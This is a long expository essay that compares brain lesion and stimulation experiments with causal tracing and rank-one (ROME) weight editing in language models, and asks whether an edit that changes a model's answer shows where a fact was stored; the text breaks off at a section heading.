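# Where the brain-stimulation analogy to language-model weight editing breaks down

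## How brain interventions are used to infer location, and why weight editing looks similar

Neuroscientists activate, silence or destroy a small part of a brain, watch how behavior changes, and infer what that part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it, run similar experiments on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They alter a chosen part of a network, watch how its answers change, and draw the same kind of inference. The analogy is most tempting for facts. For example, a model may complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle", then answer "Paris" after a researcher changes some of the numbers in one layer. It seems natural to conclude that those numbers held the fact.

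Neuroscientists have made this kind of inference for almost two centuries, and many of their conclusions had to be corrected. Whether the same errors can arise with language models depends on what the experimenter can see and change, how far the change spreads, how the rest of the system responds, and what conclusion the result supports.

### Lesions, inactivation and microstimulation

Recording can show that a neuron fires whenever something moves to the left, but not whether the animal uses that signal, so experimenters intervene to find out. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, point out that some neurons might only reflect information that later stages of processing ignore. For instance, cells in the visual cortex respond consistently to certain mismatched images in the two eyes, even though the viewer gets no coherent impression of depth from them.

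A lesion is the permanent destruction of brain tissue. In human patients it usually comes from a stroke or an injury, so researchers can't choose its location as they can in animals. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes the two standard procedures for animals. A surgeon can remove tissue by suction, which tends to cut nerve fibers that pass through it to connect other areas. An injection of ibotenic acid instead kills neurons by overstimulating them and leaves those fibers intact.

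Inactivation temporarily silences brain tissue. The drug muscimol takes full effect in 10 to 20 minutes and wears off after a few hours. A loop of cold fluid placed against the surface of the brain silences larger regions, and genetic methods make chosen neurons produce proteins that let light or a drug control their firing. Microstimulation instead passes a small current through an electrode tip to make nearby neurons and axons (the fibers that carry their signals) fire. The size of the activated region depends on the electrode and the strength of the current.

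Neuroscientists draw two inferences from these interventions. The first is that if removing a part impairs a behavior, the part is necessary for it. Brain damage anywhere may make an animal worse at everything, so this inference is much stronger when the lesion impairs one function and spares another, which neuropsychologists call a dissociation. It is stronger still when a lesion elsewhere does the reverse (a double dissociation).

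The other inference is that if activating a part produces the behavior, the part is sufficient for it. When surgeons stimulate the primary visual cortex of awake patients, the patients see a spot of light in the part of the visual field that the stimulated site represents. But a patch of cortex is sufficient only if the rest of the brain is working and can turn the local activity into an experience and a report. And "necessary" often means necessary for normal performance, since an animal may still be able to do the task badly without the part.

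Permanent damage to a brain region and temporary disruption of it can also have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite studies of the frontal eye fields, a region involved in controlling gaze. Patients with permanent lesions there are worse at holding back unwanted eye movements, but people are better at it when an experimenter briefly disrupts the region with magnetic pulses through the scalp.

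### Motion perception and area MT

Motion perception offers one of the strongest cases in neuroscience for identifying what a small region contributes to behavior. The region is the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where most neurons are direction-selective, meaning each fires most for movement in one preferred direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, put the share at more than 90 percent. A later review, *Auditory and Visual Motion Processing and Integration in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, gives about 85 percent, compared with about 15 percent in the primary visual cortex. Neighboring MT neurons share a preferred direction and form columns, so one electrode tip can reach a fairly uniform group.

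Newsome and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to watch a field of flickering dots. On each trial, some percentage of the dots moved together in one direction while the rest reappeared at random places. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkey to be right 82 percent of the time.

Newsome and Pare (1988), in *A selective impairment of motion perception*, measured such thresholds after chemical lesions of MT. A single injection of ibotenic acid typically destroyed only 2 to 3 square millimeters of cortex, at the point on MT's map that matched the position of the dots. In the monkey whose results Newsome and colleagues show, thresholds rose the next day to between three and eight times their earlier level. Thresholds did not change for dots on the other side of the visual field, which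 the undamaged hemisphere handles. They also stayed the same when the monkey judged the orientation of a faint stationary grating in the affected half of the field. These results rule out a general loss of attention or eyesight. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

With daily practice, the monkey's performance returned to normal within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, never fully recovered, though its deficit shrank after the first week. MT is therefore necessary for the best performance on this task, but other pathways can make up part of the loss.

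Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that, despite the lesion results, MT might only supply a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that holds the signals on which the judgment depends. They then recorded from 60 MT neurons while monkeys did the task, and calculated how well an observer could judge direction by comparing one neuron's firing with that of an imagined neuron that preferred the opposite direction. For 76 percent of the neurons, the resulting threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's own. So the signal in MT was good enough to support the judgment, but it was still unclear whether the monkey used it.

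Microstimulation came closer to settling that. On a random half of the trials, the team passed a current of 10 microamperes at 200 pulses per second into a cluster of MT neurons while the dots were on the screen. They expected the current to directly activate neurons within about 85 micrometers of the electrode tip. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it made the monkey report the neurons' preferred direction more often. The shift matched the effect of adding 7.7 percent more dots moving that way in one experiment and 20.1 percent more in another. At two sites 250 micrometers apart with opposite preferred directions, stimulation pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The preferred directions and the eye movements that reported them varied widely from site to site, so the current probably wasn't just driving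 the eyes.

The lesion and stimulation results are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because each addresses the other's main weakness. A loss of nonspecific drive from MT could explain the lesion results, but it could hardly explain why stimulation biases the judgment toward the direction the stimulated cells prefer. Stimulation might, however, force a signal into the decision by a route the monkey does not ordinarily use, in which case MT could sway the judgment without normally informing it. The lesion results are evidence against this, because the judgment gets worse without MT.

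Even in this case, stimulation only biased a judgment about dots that were on the screen; it did not create the appearance of motion from nothing. Newsome and colleagues had also chosen a display that suited MT and gave other mechanisms little information to use. They say their results do not imply that most motion perception depends on MT. Evidence from people comes closer to showing that stimulation can create the appearance of motion. Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011), in *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, report that stimulating the corresponding human area produced illusions of movement in a study of three patients.

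### The parts of a transformer

Current language models run on a kind of neural network called a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and the network then computes a probability for every token that might come next.

Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream and adds something back to it, in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that what the network has computed at "Needle" can affect what it computes at "in". The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for the residual stream at one position, the usual arrangement is:

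- after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier positions)
- after the MLP layer: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′), where MLP(x′) = W₂ f(W₁ x′)

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so an early layer's output can reach any later layer directly.

A weight is a number that is set during training and then stays the same for every input, roughly like the strength of a synapse. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes for one particular input and then discards. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives a small example in which an artificial neuron receives three activations, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, through weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives 0.67, which becomes the neuron's own activation. A different sentence would produce different activations,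 but the three weights would stay the same. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only one run of the network, whereas a change to a weight stays in the network until someone reverses it.

### The analogy as an argument

Researchers can do to a transformer most of what neuroscientists do to a brain. Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. This looks more like stimulation, though the network itself produced the inserted pattern. A table in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists optogenetics (the control of neurons by light) and single-neuron recording alongside activation patching.

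The work on facts goes a step further and rewrites weights. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, picks out layers that matter for the answer, and a method named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) then inserts a new fact by changing a weight matrix. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, likens causal interventions on models to lesion studies and presents the Space Needle edit as an insight into how models store facts. Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

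1. Before the edit, the model says that the Space Needle is in Seattle.
2. A researcher changes certain weights in one MLP layer and nothing else.
3. Afterwards the model says Paris, ideally while its answers about other buildings stay as they were.
4. So the changed weights were where the model kept the fact about Seattle.

Steps 1 to 3 are observations. Step 4 follows from them only if we also assume that the weights must have stored the fact beforehand for changing them to redirect the answer in this way.

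Tracing locates a capability in a module's weights only if we assume that a module with important activations implements the capability itself. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the importance of the activations does not by itself establish this. A module's activation depends on everything upstream of it, so a researcher who restores that activation may be restoring the result of earlier computation.

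### Causal relevance and causal role

Interpretability researchers have looked to neuroscience for guidance on this kind of gap, as in the position paper *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), which offers a general framework. Conversely, Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that neuroscientists should test their analysis methods on artificial networks, because there is little empirical evidence that those methods quickly find what they are meant to find.

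*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to apply these lessons to interpretability. It proposes five principles and a preliminary one that underlies them all, which is that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. Activation patching, for instance, can give different answers if the researcher corrupts the input differently or uses a different score.

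Each of the five principles addresses a different gap between an observation and a claim about mechanism. First, researchers should treat the unit of explanation, whether a single neuron or a whole population, as a hypothesis. (In the prefrontal cortex, population activity still carries information about a task after the analyst excludes every individually selective neuron.) Second, they should distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Third, they should distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Fourth, they should work out how the roles of different parts depend on one another. Fifth, they should check which features of the explanation still hold when the task, scale or training run changes, and revise the unit of explanation if necessary.

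The distinction between causal relevance and causal role bears most directly on weight editing. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and several different operations may fit the same effect. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with songbirds, in which briefly silencing a brain region and permanently destroying it have different consequences. They propose stating the operation that the component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects and what it should leave unchanged. The MT work took a similar approach. Lesions established that the area was relevant, and researchers then tested a specific role by predicting which way stimulation at each site would shift the monkey's judgment. In the Space Needle case, the change from Seattle to Paris shows that the edited layer is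 relevant to the answer, but it doesn't establish that the layer's role was to store the fact.

Finding out how several parts work together can take yet another experiment. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neural activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. So either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone would not have revealed.

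### What is supposed to set transformers apart

Transformers have four properties that, on the optimistic view, should spare interpretability researchers much of this trouble. All four appear in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who mostly studies image-recognition networks and considers that work much easier than a neuroscientist's. All four depend on access to the weights, which, as Ku and colleagues note, the developers of many leading systems do not share.

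A researcher can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of inputs, whereas a neuroscientist can reach only some of an animal's cells and show it only so many stimuli. Runs on the network are also repeatable, with no recording noise or fatigue, and anyone who missed a measurement can go back to the same, unchanged neurons. Even researchers at different institutions can study the same network, down to a particular neuron that they all know as a car detector.

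Researchers can also read and edit every weight, or connection strength, in an artificial network. Neuroscientists have worked hard to map which neurons connect to which, and such a map would still lack the strengths of the connections. The last property is that researchers can intervene on any component, by switching it off or setting it to a chosen value. According to the essay, optogenetics has given neuroscientists something similar, but such manipulation is trivial in an artificial network. Its examples include an image generator that stopped drawing trees or windows after researchers ablated certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that they blinded to one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

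## How causal tracing and rank-one editing work

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and ROME, the two procedures behind the Space Needle edit, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used tracing to choose which weights to edit, and took the success of the edits as confirmation of what tracing had suggested. The case that these weights store facts therefore depends on both procedures, and on the view that MLP layers act as memories, which links the two.

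### Three runs of one prompt

In this work, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" contains the subject and relation, and the model has to predict the object.

The first run is the clean run. The researcher gives the model the prompt, records the residual stream at every token position and layer, and notes the probability P of "Seattle".

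In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens in the subject's name, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model still receives a question about a downtown, but hardly any information about which building. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P₀.

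The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. This time, at one token position and one layer, the researcher overwrites the activation with its value from the clean run. Every later step then runs normally on this mixture of one clean state and many corrupted ones, and the probability of "Seattle" becomes P₁. Two differences summarize the outcome:

- total effect = P − P₀
- indirect effect of the restored state = P₁ − P₀

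Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60 to 10 percent, and restoring one state raises it to 35 percent. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 25. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Here the cause is the subject's name, and the intermediate variable is a vector inside the network.

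Repeating the restored run for every position and layer gives a map of indirect effects. The effects do not add up to the total effect, because the same information passes through many states in turn. For example, the model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at the last token, so restoring that state always recovers the clean answer completely. A large indirect effect can therefore mean only that the answer passes through that state.

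Researchers still use the procedure, with changes mostly to the scoring. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, divide each fact's indirect effect by its total effect to compare models that noise disrupts to different degrees. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) replaces the probability with the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. For the location of a Virginia state road, for example, the two answers are Virginia and Milan. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies the three runs to SpiritLM, which handles speech as well as text.

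### The early site in GPT-2 XL

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, small by current standards. Meng and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly and ran each with ten samples of noise. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.47 percent in the corrupted ones. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

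Restoring a state had a strong effect in two areas of the map. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is no surprise given that the prediction comes out there. The other was the last token of the subject ("le", since the tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le") in the middle layers. The average indirect effect at this early site peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15, which is almost half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives 15.0 percent as the average probability after this restoration, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

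Tokens in GPT-2 XL can't attend to later tokens, so the state at the early site, "le", depends only on "The Space Needle" and not on the question that follows. That state might contain facts about the Space Needle, including its location in Seattle, from which later layers select the relevant one. It might instead contain little more than a clean identification of the building. Restoring it would help in either case, so the result doesn't show which it contains.

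### Restoring ten layers at a time

To narrow this down, Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLP layers add to the residual stream, or only what attention adds. Restoring a single layer's contribution generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once, from four below the layer in question to five above it, and plotted the result at that layer.

With this window, the average indirect effect of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points at the last subject token, where attention reached only 1.6 points. Attention had the larger effect at the last token of the prompt, which fits the idea that it carries the information to where the model uses it.

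Restoring a window of ten layers at once makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single layer. The MLP peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the network. Adjacent windows share nine of their ten layers, so the plot would have a smooth peak even if only a few scattered layers mattered.

Some individual facts also differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric" when the model gave the company's headquarters as Tokyo. In a prompt about a musician, no part of the name was decisive, and the model's answer, the piano, seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing".

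### Cutting the MLP layers out of the path

The paper's most informative tracing experiment is a control that restores a clean state while blocking its effect on the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues first recorded what each MLP layer added at the subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that token as before, but held the MLP outputs there at the recorded values. The clean state could still travel through the residual stream and attention, but it could not change the MLP outputs at that token.

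Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. When the team froze attention at the token instead, this difference between layers did not appear. This suggests that a clean state from a low layer helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, whereas a state from a higher layer has already been through that processing.

This is good evidence that the answer depends on something the middle MLP layers do to the subject's representation, but weaker evidence that they retrieve "Seattle". They might instead turn three word fragments into a representation of a familiar building, which later layers could use to find the city. Freezing the middle layers would block that too. Freezing also differs from removal because the frozen layers keep adding what they computed from the noisy name, which may interfere with the clean state.

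In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the expected early MLP site. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. But the freezing control suggested that the MLP layers mattered more. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, freezing the attention layers with the most concentrated effect reduced the indirect effect by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the MLP layers.

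Choe and colleagues argue that the control understates what attention does, because information can get around a frozen attention layer by other routes. When they set the output of attention to zero at the last subject token, over five consecutive layers, far fewer of the model's top predictions were words associated with the subject. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers.

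That conclusion goes further than the result supports. Attention also carries information from "Space" and "Need" to "le", and a model that cannot assemble the name will fail wherever it stores its facts. Meng and colleagues had suggested something similar for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which show stronger early attention effects than GPT-2 XL and, having fewer layers, may have to assemble the name in just one or two. Park and Jo found that MLP layers carried most of the early effect in a larger Qwen model, with a secondary contribution from attention. They found the same early site in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right, though the peaks there were weaker and more spread out.

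### Treating an MLP layer as a memory

Causal tracing does not change any weights, so Meng and colleagues needed an account of how activations at the early site relate to weights. They took it from the theory of linear associative memory, which dates from the 1970s.

An MLP layer's output is W₂ f(W₁x′). With k = f(W₁x′), the vector halfway through the layer, and W = W₂, the output is v = Wk. On the associative-memory view, k is a key that identifies the subject, v is a value that contains what the model has learned about the subject, and W is the memory that maps keys to values.

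Suppose that training has stored many such pairs in W. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys, and the columns of V the corresponding values. A single matrix usually can't match every pair exactly, so assume that W is the best compromise, the one that minimizes the summed squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

- WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ marks a transpose. To add a new pair, k\* and v\*, we look for a matrix Ŵ that keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The exact condition adds one term, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers (unknowns whose values the condition will fix):

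- ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Now write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. V disappears, which leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the edit:

- Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Applying Ŵ to k\* must yield v\*, and this condition determines Λ:

- Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the output we want for this key and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited layer gives exactly the output we want for k\*. Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row vector, so their product is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The column determines what the edit adds to the layer's output, and the row determines how strongly each key triggers it. C records which components of ordinary keys tend to be large together. Of all the rows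 that would produce the right output for k\*, the formula uses the one with the smallest average squared response to ordinary keys.

In practice nobody knows the stored pairs, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys. They recorded these keys while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles, taking every token, not just names. The estimate only needs to be correct up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels out of the formula.

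### Finding the key and the value

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues made their edits at layer 18, near the center of the MLP effect. The key at the last subject token changes with the text before the subject's name, so they computed k\* by averaging that key over various short random prefixes. (The number of prefixes is 50 in the main text and 20 in the appendix.) Edits based on the bare prompt scored 86.1 out of 100 overall, compared with 89.2 with averaging.

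The value takes more work. The new object is Paris, and there is no place in the network from which to read off a ready-made vector for "located in Paris". So the researchers search for one. They replace the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, let the layers above process it, and adjust z by gradient descent for up to 20 steps. The quantity they minimize has two parts:

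- the average, over the random prefixes, of −log(probability of "Paris" after the prompt)
- a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a"

The first part of the objective rewards vectors that make the model answer "Paris". The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is meant to keep the model treating the Space Needle as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search. The resulting vector, v\*, gets the rest of this particular network to produce the new answer. The researchers then compute Ŵ and overwrite W with it. The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

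The team's released code departs from the formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that it uses the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. The denominator of Λ then involves two different keys, and if it is close to zero, the change to the weights is enormous. A single such edit could break the model, making it repeat one word over and over. When the averaged key was used throughout, the changes were orders of magnitude smaller, and the sudden collapses did not recur over 5,000 successive edits.

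Even the correct formula guarantees the new output only for the averaged key, which the model may never produce exactly. This hardly matters for most subjects, but *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that, for the facts that had caused collapses, the bare prompt produces a key so different from the average that the corrected edit often fails. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one of the random prefixes to the prompt made these edits work every time, but only about 17 percent of them also worked on paraphrases.

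### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so that the two components of a key are typically large together. The layer currently returns (1, 0) for the key k\* = (1, 0), and we want it to return v\* = (0, 1).

1. The inverse C⁻¹ has rows (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), so C⁻¹k\* = (4/3, −2/3).
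2. The denominator is (4/3)(1) + (−2/3)(0) = 4/3.
3. The numerator is v\* − Wk\* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−3/4, 3/4).
4. The column Λ times the row (4/3, −2/3) is a matrix with rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).
5. Adding the identity gives Ŵ, with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

Multiplying Ŵ by (1, 0) gives its first column, (0, 1), which is v\*, as intended. The edit also changes the second column, so it alters the output for some other keys.

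The formula edits the identity matrix in this example even though that matrix stores no facts. The derivation assumes that W is a memory that stores earlier pairs, but the calculation is the same for any matrix of the right size.

### What Meng and colleagues concluded

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and for 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts. The right answer was still more probable than the false one for 75.4 percent of prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should have left alone, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. When they tried other layers and tokens, edits at the last subject token worked best, and edits around layer 18 carried over to paraphrases most reliably.

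Meng and colleagues compared the ROME edit with an edit to the attention weights of layer 33, part of the late site. After the attention edit, the model would repeat that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but when asked a different question it described the tower as a symbol of France. After the ROME edit, it placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it.

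"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first proposes the localized factual association hypothesis on the basis of causal traces. Under this hypothesis, middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties of it that the model has memorized. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the last token. Recall is therefore localized by module type (MLP), layer range (the middle) and token position (the end of the subject's name).

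Only the first two of these could describe a place where a fact is stored. An MLP layer applies the same weights at every token position, so "at the last subject token" describes when the model uses the weights but doesn't narrow down which weights they are.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that any fact could equally well be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers. Earlier work had found that swapping layers in a transformer barely affects its behavior, and the paper infers from this that no middle layer has a special role. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that this layer can hold "Paris", but gives no reason to think that "Seattle" was there before. The paper nonetheless presents the layer-by-layer results as confirming that MLP layers store the facts. Later researchers tested that inference directly.

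"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" acknowledges some of ROME's limits. ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not carry over to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. The paper did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### The nearest operations on a brain

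Most steps have a rough counterpart in neuroscience, but the counterpart is often a different kind of operation from what "stimulation" and "lesion" suggest.

| Step | Nearest brain operation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Record the clean run | Recording neurons during normal behavior | Electrodes sample only some of the cells |
| Add noise to the subject's embeddings | Degrading the stimulus, as when fewer dots move together | The noise enters after the words have become vectors |
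| Restore a clean state | None; microstimulation comes closest | Current cannot reproduce an earlier pattern of activity |
| Hold MLP layers at corrupted outputs | Inactivating one area while stimulating another | The frozen layers stay active |
| Average the key over contexts | Averaging a cell's responses over repeated trials | ROME uses the average to construct the edit |
| Search for the value v\* | Adjusting a current until behavior changes | Gradient descent adjusts every component of the vector at once |
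| Write the new matrix | None; a change in synaptic strengths comes closest | Nobody can set all the synapses in an area to calculated values |

Neither causal tracing nor rank-one editing includes anything like a lesion. In its corrupted run, causal tracing damages the input but leaves the network intact, and ROME replaces the layer's output for one key instead of deleting it.

Neuroscience has no real equivalent of the restoration step. To carry it out in area MT, experimenters would have to record every neuron there while the monkey watched dots moving clearly to the left, then reproduce that activity, spike for spike, while the monkey watched dots moving at random. No experiment has restored a brain state exactly from another trial. Newsome and colleagues used current to test the effect of extra activity in a group of similar cells, whereas causal tracing tests what the model would have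 answered if one particular vector had been exactly as it was when the name was legible.

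## What full observation and repeatable runs settle

Neuroscientists can't find out what a monkey would have reported on a particular trial if its brain activity had been slightly different, because they know too little about what happened inside the monkey and can't rerun the trial. Researchers who use causal tracing can answer the equivalent question about a language model.

### What a brain experiment leaves unknown

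Some of the uncertainty concerns the intervention itself. Newsome and colleagues could only estimate how far from the electrode tip the electrical current activated neurons, and they had no list of the cells it reached.

They also knew little about what the other neurons were doing at the time. Recording has since improved greatly. Papaioannou and Medini (2022), in *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, describe probes with several thousand recording sites that pick up about 10,000 neurons at once in freely moving animals. That is still a tiny sample, since the human primary visual cortex alone has about 150 million. Microscopes can follow many neighboring cells without an electrode, but they usually track the calcium that enters a cell when it fires. With ordinary scanning mirrors, they take at most about 60 images per second, while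 an electrode easily resolves timing to less than a millisecond. Light can also activate several hundred chosen neurons at a time, far more selectively than a current can, though Papaioannou and Medini warn of off-target effects with light too.

Even with better recording, Newsome and colleagues could not have observed the same trial both with and without current. They could only compare trials with current to other trials without it. Suppose a monkey reports leftward motion on 50 of 100 trials without current and on 70 of 100 with it. The average effect is 20 percentage points, but the current may have changed anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of the judgments. It may have only turned 20 "right" answers into "left", or it may have turned 50 answers to "left" and 30 to "right". Both give the same totals, so we can't tell which judgments the current changed.

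### One prompt, two runs

A transformer with open weights, meaning weights that anyone can download, removes all of these unknowns. The researcher specifies the intervention down to the last component of the vector, so there is no doubt about where it was applied (how far its consequences spread is a separate matter). Software can record every activation in every layer. And the researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with the change and once without. For an input x, an intervention i and a score g, such as the probability of "Seattle", the effect is

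- effect(x, i) = g(x with i) − g(x without i)

The indirect effect in causal tracing is a difference of this kind, so it can be calculated without averaging over trials. Repeating the calculation for 100 prompts shows exactly which answers changed and in which direction. The monkey experiment could not provide this information.

Causal tracing adds random noise to the embeddings, but the corrupted and restored runs use the same noise, so the restored activation is the only difference between them. If researchers drew new noise for the restored run, a lucky draw might look like an effect of the restoration. The effect is exact for each noise sample, but it may differ between samples because the model's response depends on the noise.

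The same comparison works for weight edits. The researcher keeps a copy of the old matrix, runs the prompt with each version, and can put the old one back afterwards.

### The network as a causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets this out as a deterministic structural causal model. Such a model consists of variables and an equation for each one that determines its value from the others. A small network with input X, hidden activations H₁ and H₂, and output Y has three equations:

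- H₁ = f₁(X)
- H₂ = f₂(H₁)
- Y = f₃(H₂)

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. Setting a neuron to zero replaces its equation with a constant, and activation patching replaces it with a value from another run. A ROME edit would replace v = Wk with v = Ŵk, so the layer's output still depends on its input, but through a different matrix.

A comparable model of a brain would need an extra term in each equation for everything the experimenter did not record, as in H₂ = f₂(H₁, ε). Every trial would have its own ε, so a stimulated trial and an unstimulated one would differ in ε as well as in the current. Asiaee's network has no such term, so x and i fully determine every activation and the output. The only randomness comes from how the researcher draws prompts from a distribution D and interventions from a distribution Π.

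For activation patching, Asiaee scores each run by the share of the clean behavior that the patch recovers:

- Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. A patch that makes the right answer even less likely than the noise did therefore scores 0, the same as a patch with no effect. With the earlier figures for "Seattle" (60 percent clean, 10 percent corrupted, 35 percent restored), Δ = (35 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.5. Δ is exact for one prompt and one patch, but researchers usually report an average over D and Π, which they can only estimate from a sample.

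### Olah's comparison

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists two more advantages that come largely from the image-recognition networks he was working on.

One is that these networks reuse the same neuron at every location in an image. By his count, the early visual layers of the InceptionV1 network have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study one by one. Transformers also reuse their weights at every token position, but GPT-2 XL still has 6,400 distinct neurons in each of its 48 MLP layers.

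The other is feature visualization. Researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron respond more. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron is detecting more than an ear. The method is harder to use with text because a prompt consists of whole tokens and can't change in tiny steps.

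Papaioannou and Medini describe genetically encoded calcium indicators that let experimenters return to the same network of cells over time. This narrows one gap between neuroscience and language-model research, because Olah points out that neuroscientists quickly lose access to a neuron they have been studying.

Olah made a similar case in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), by a neuroscientist who attended, he argued that if we can't understand language models, we probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee accepted the technical point, because researchers can freeze and reset a model's weights and run far more tests on it than on a mouse. But the talk did not go over well, and the attendee thought Olah had misjudged an audience that mostly wanted to understand animals.

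### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

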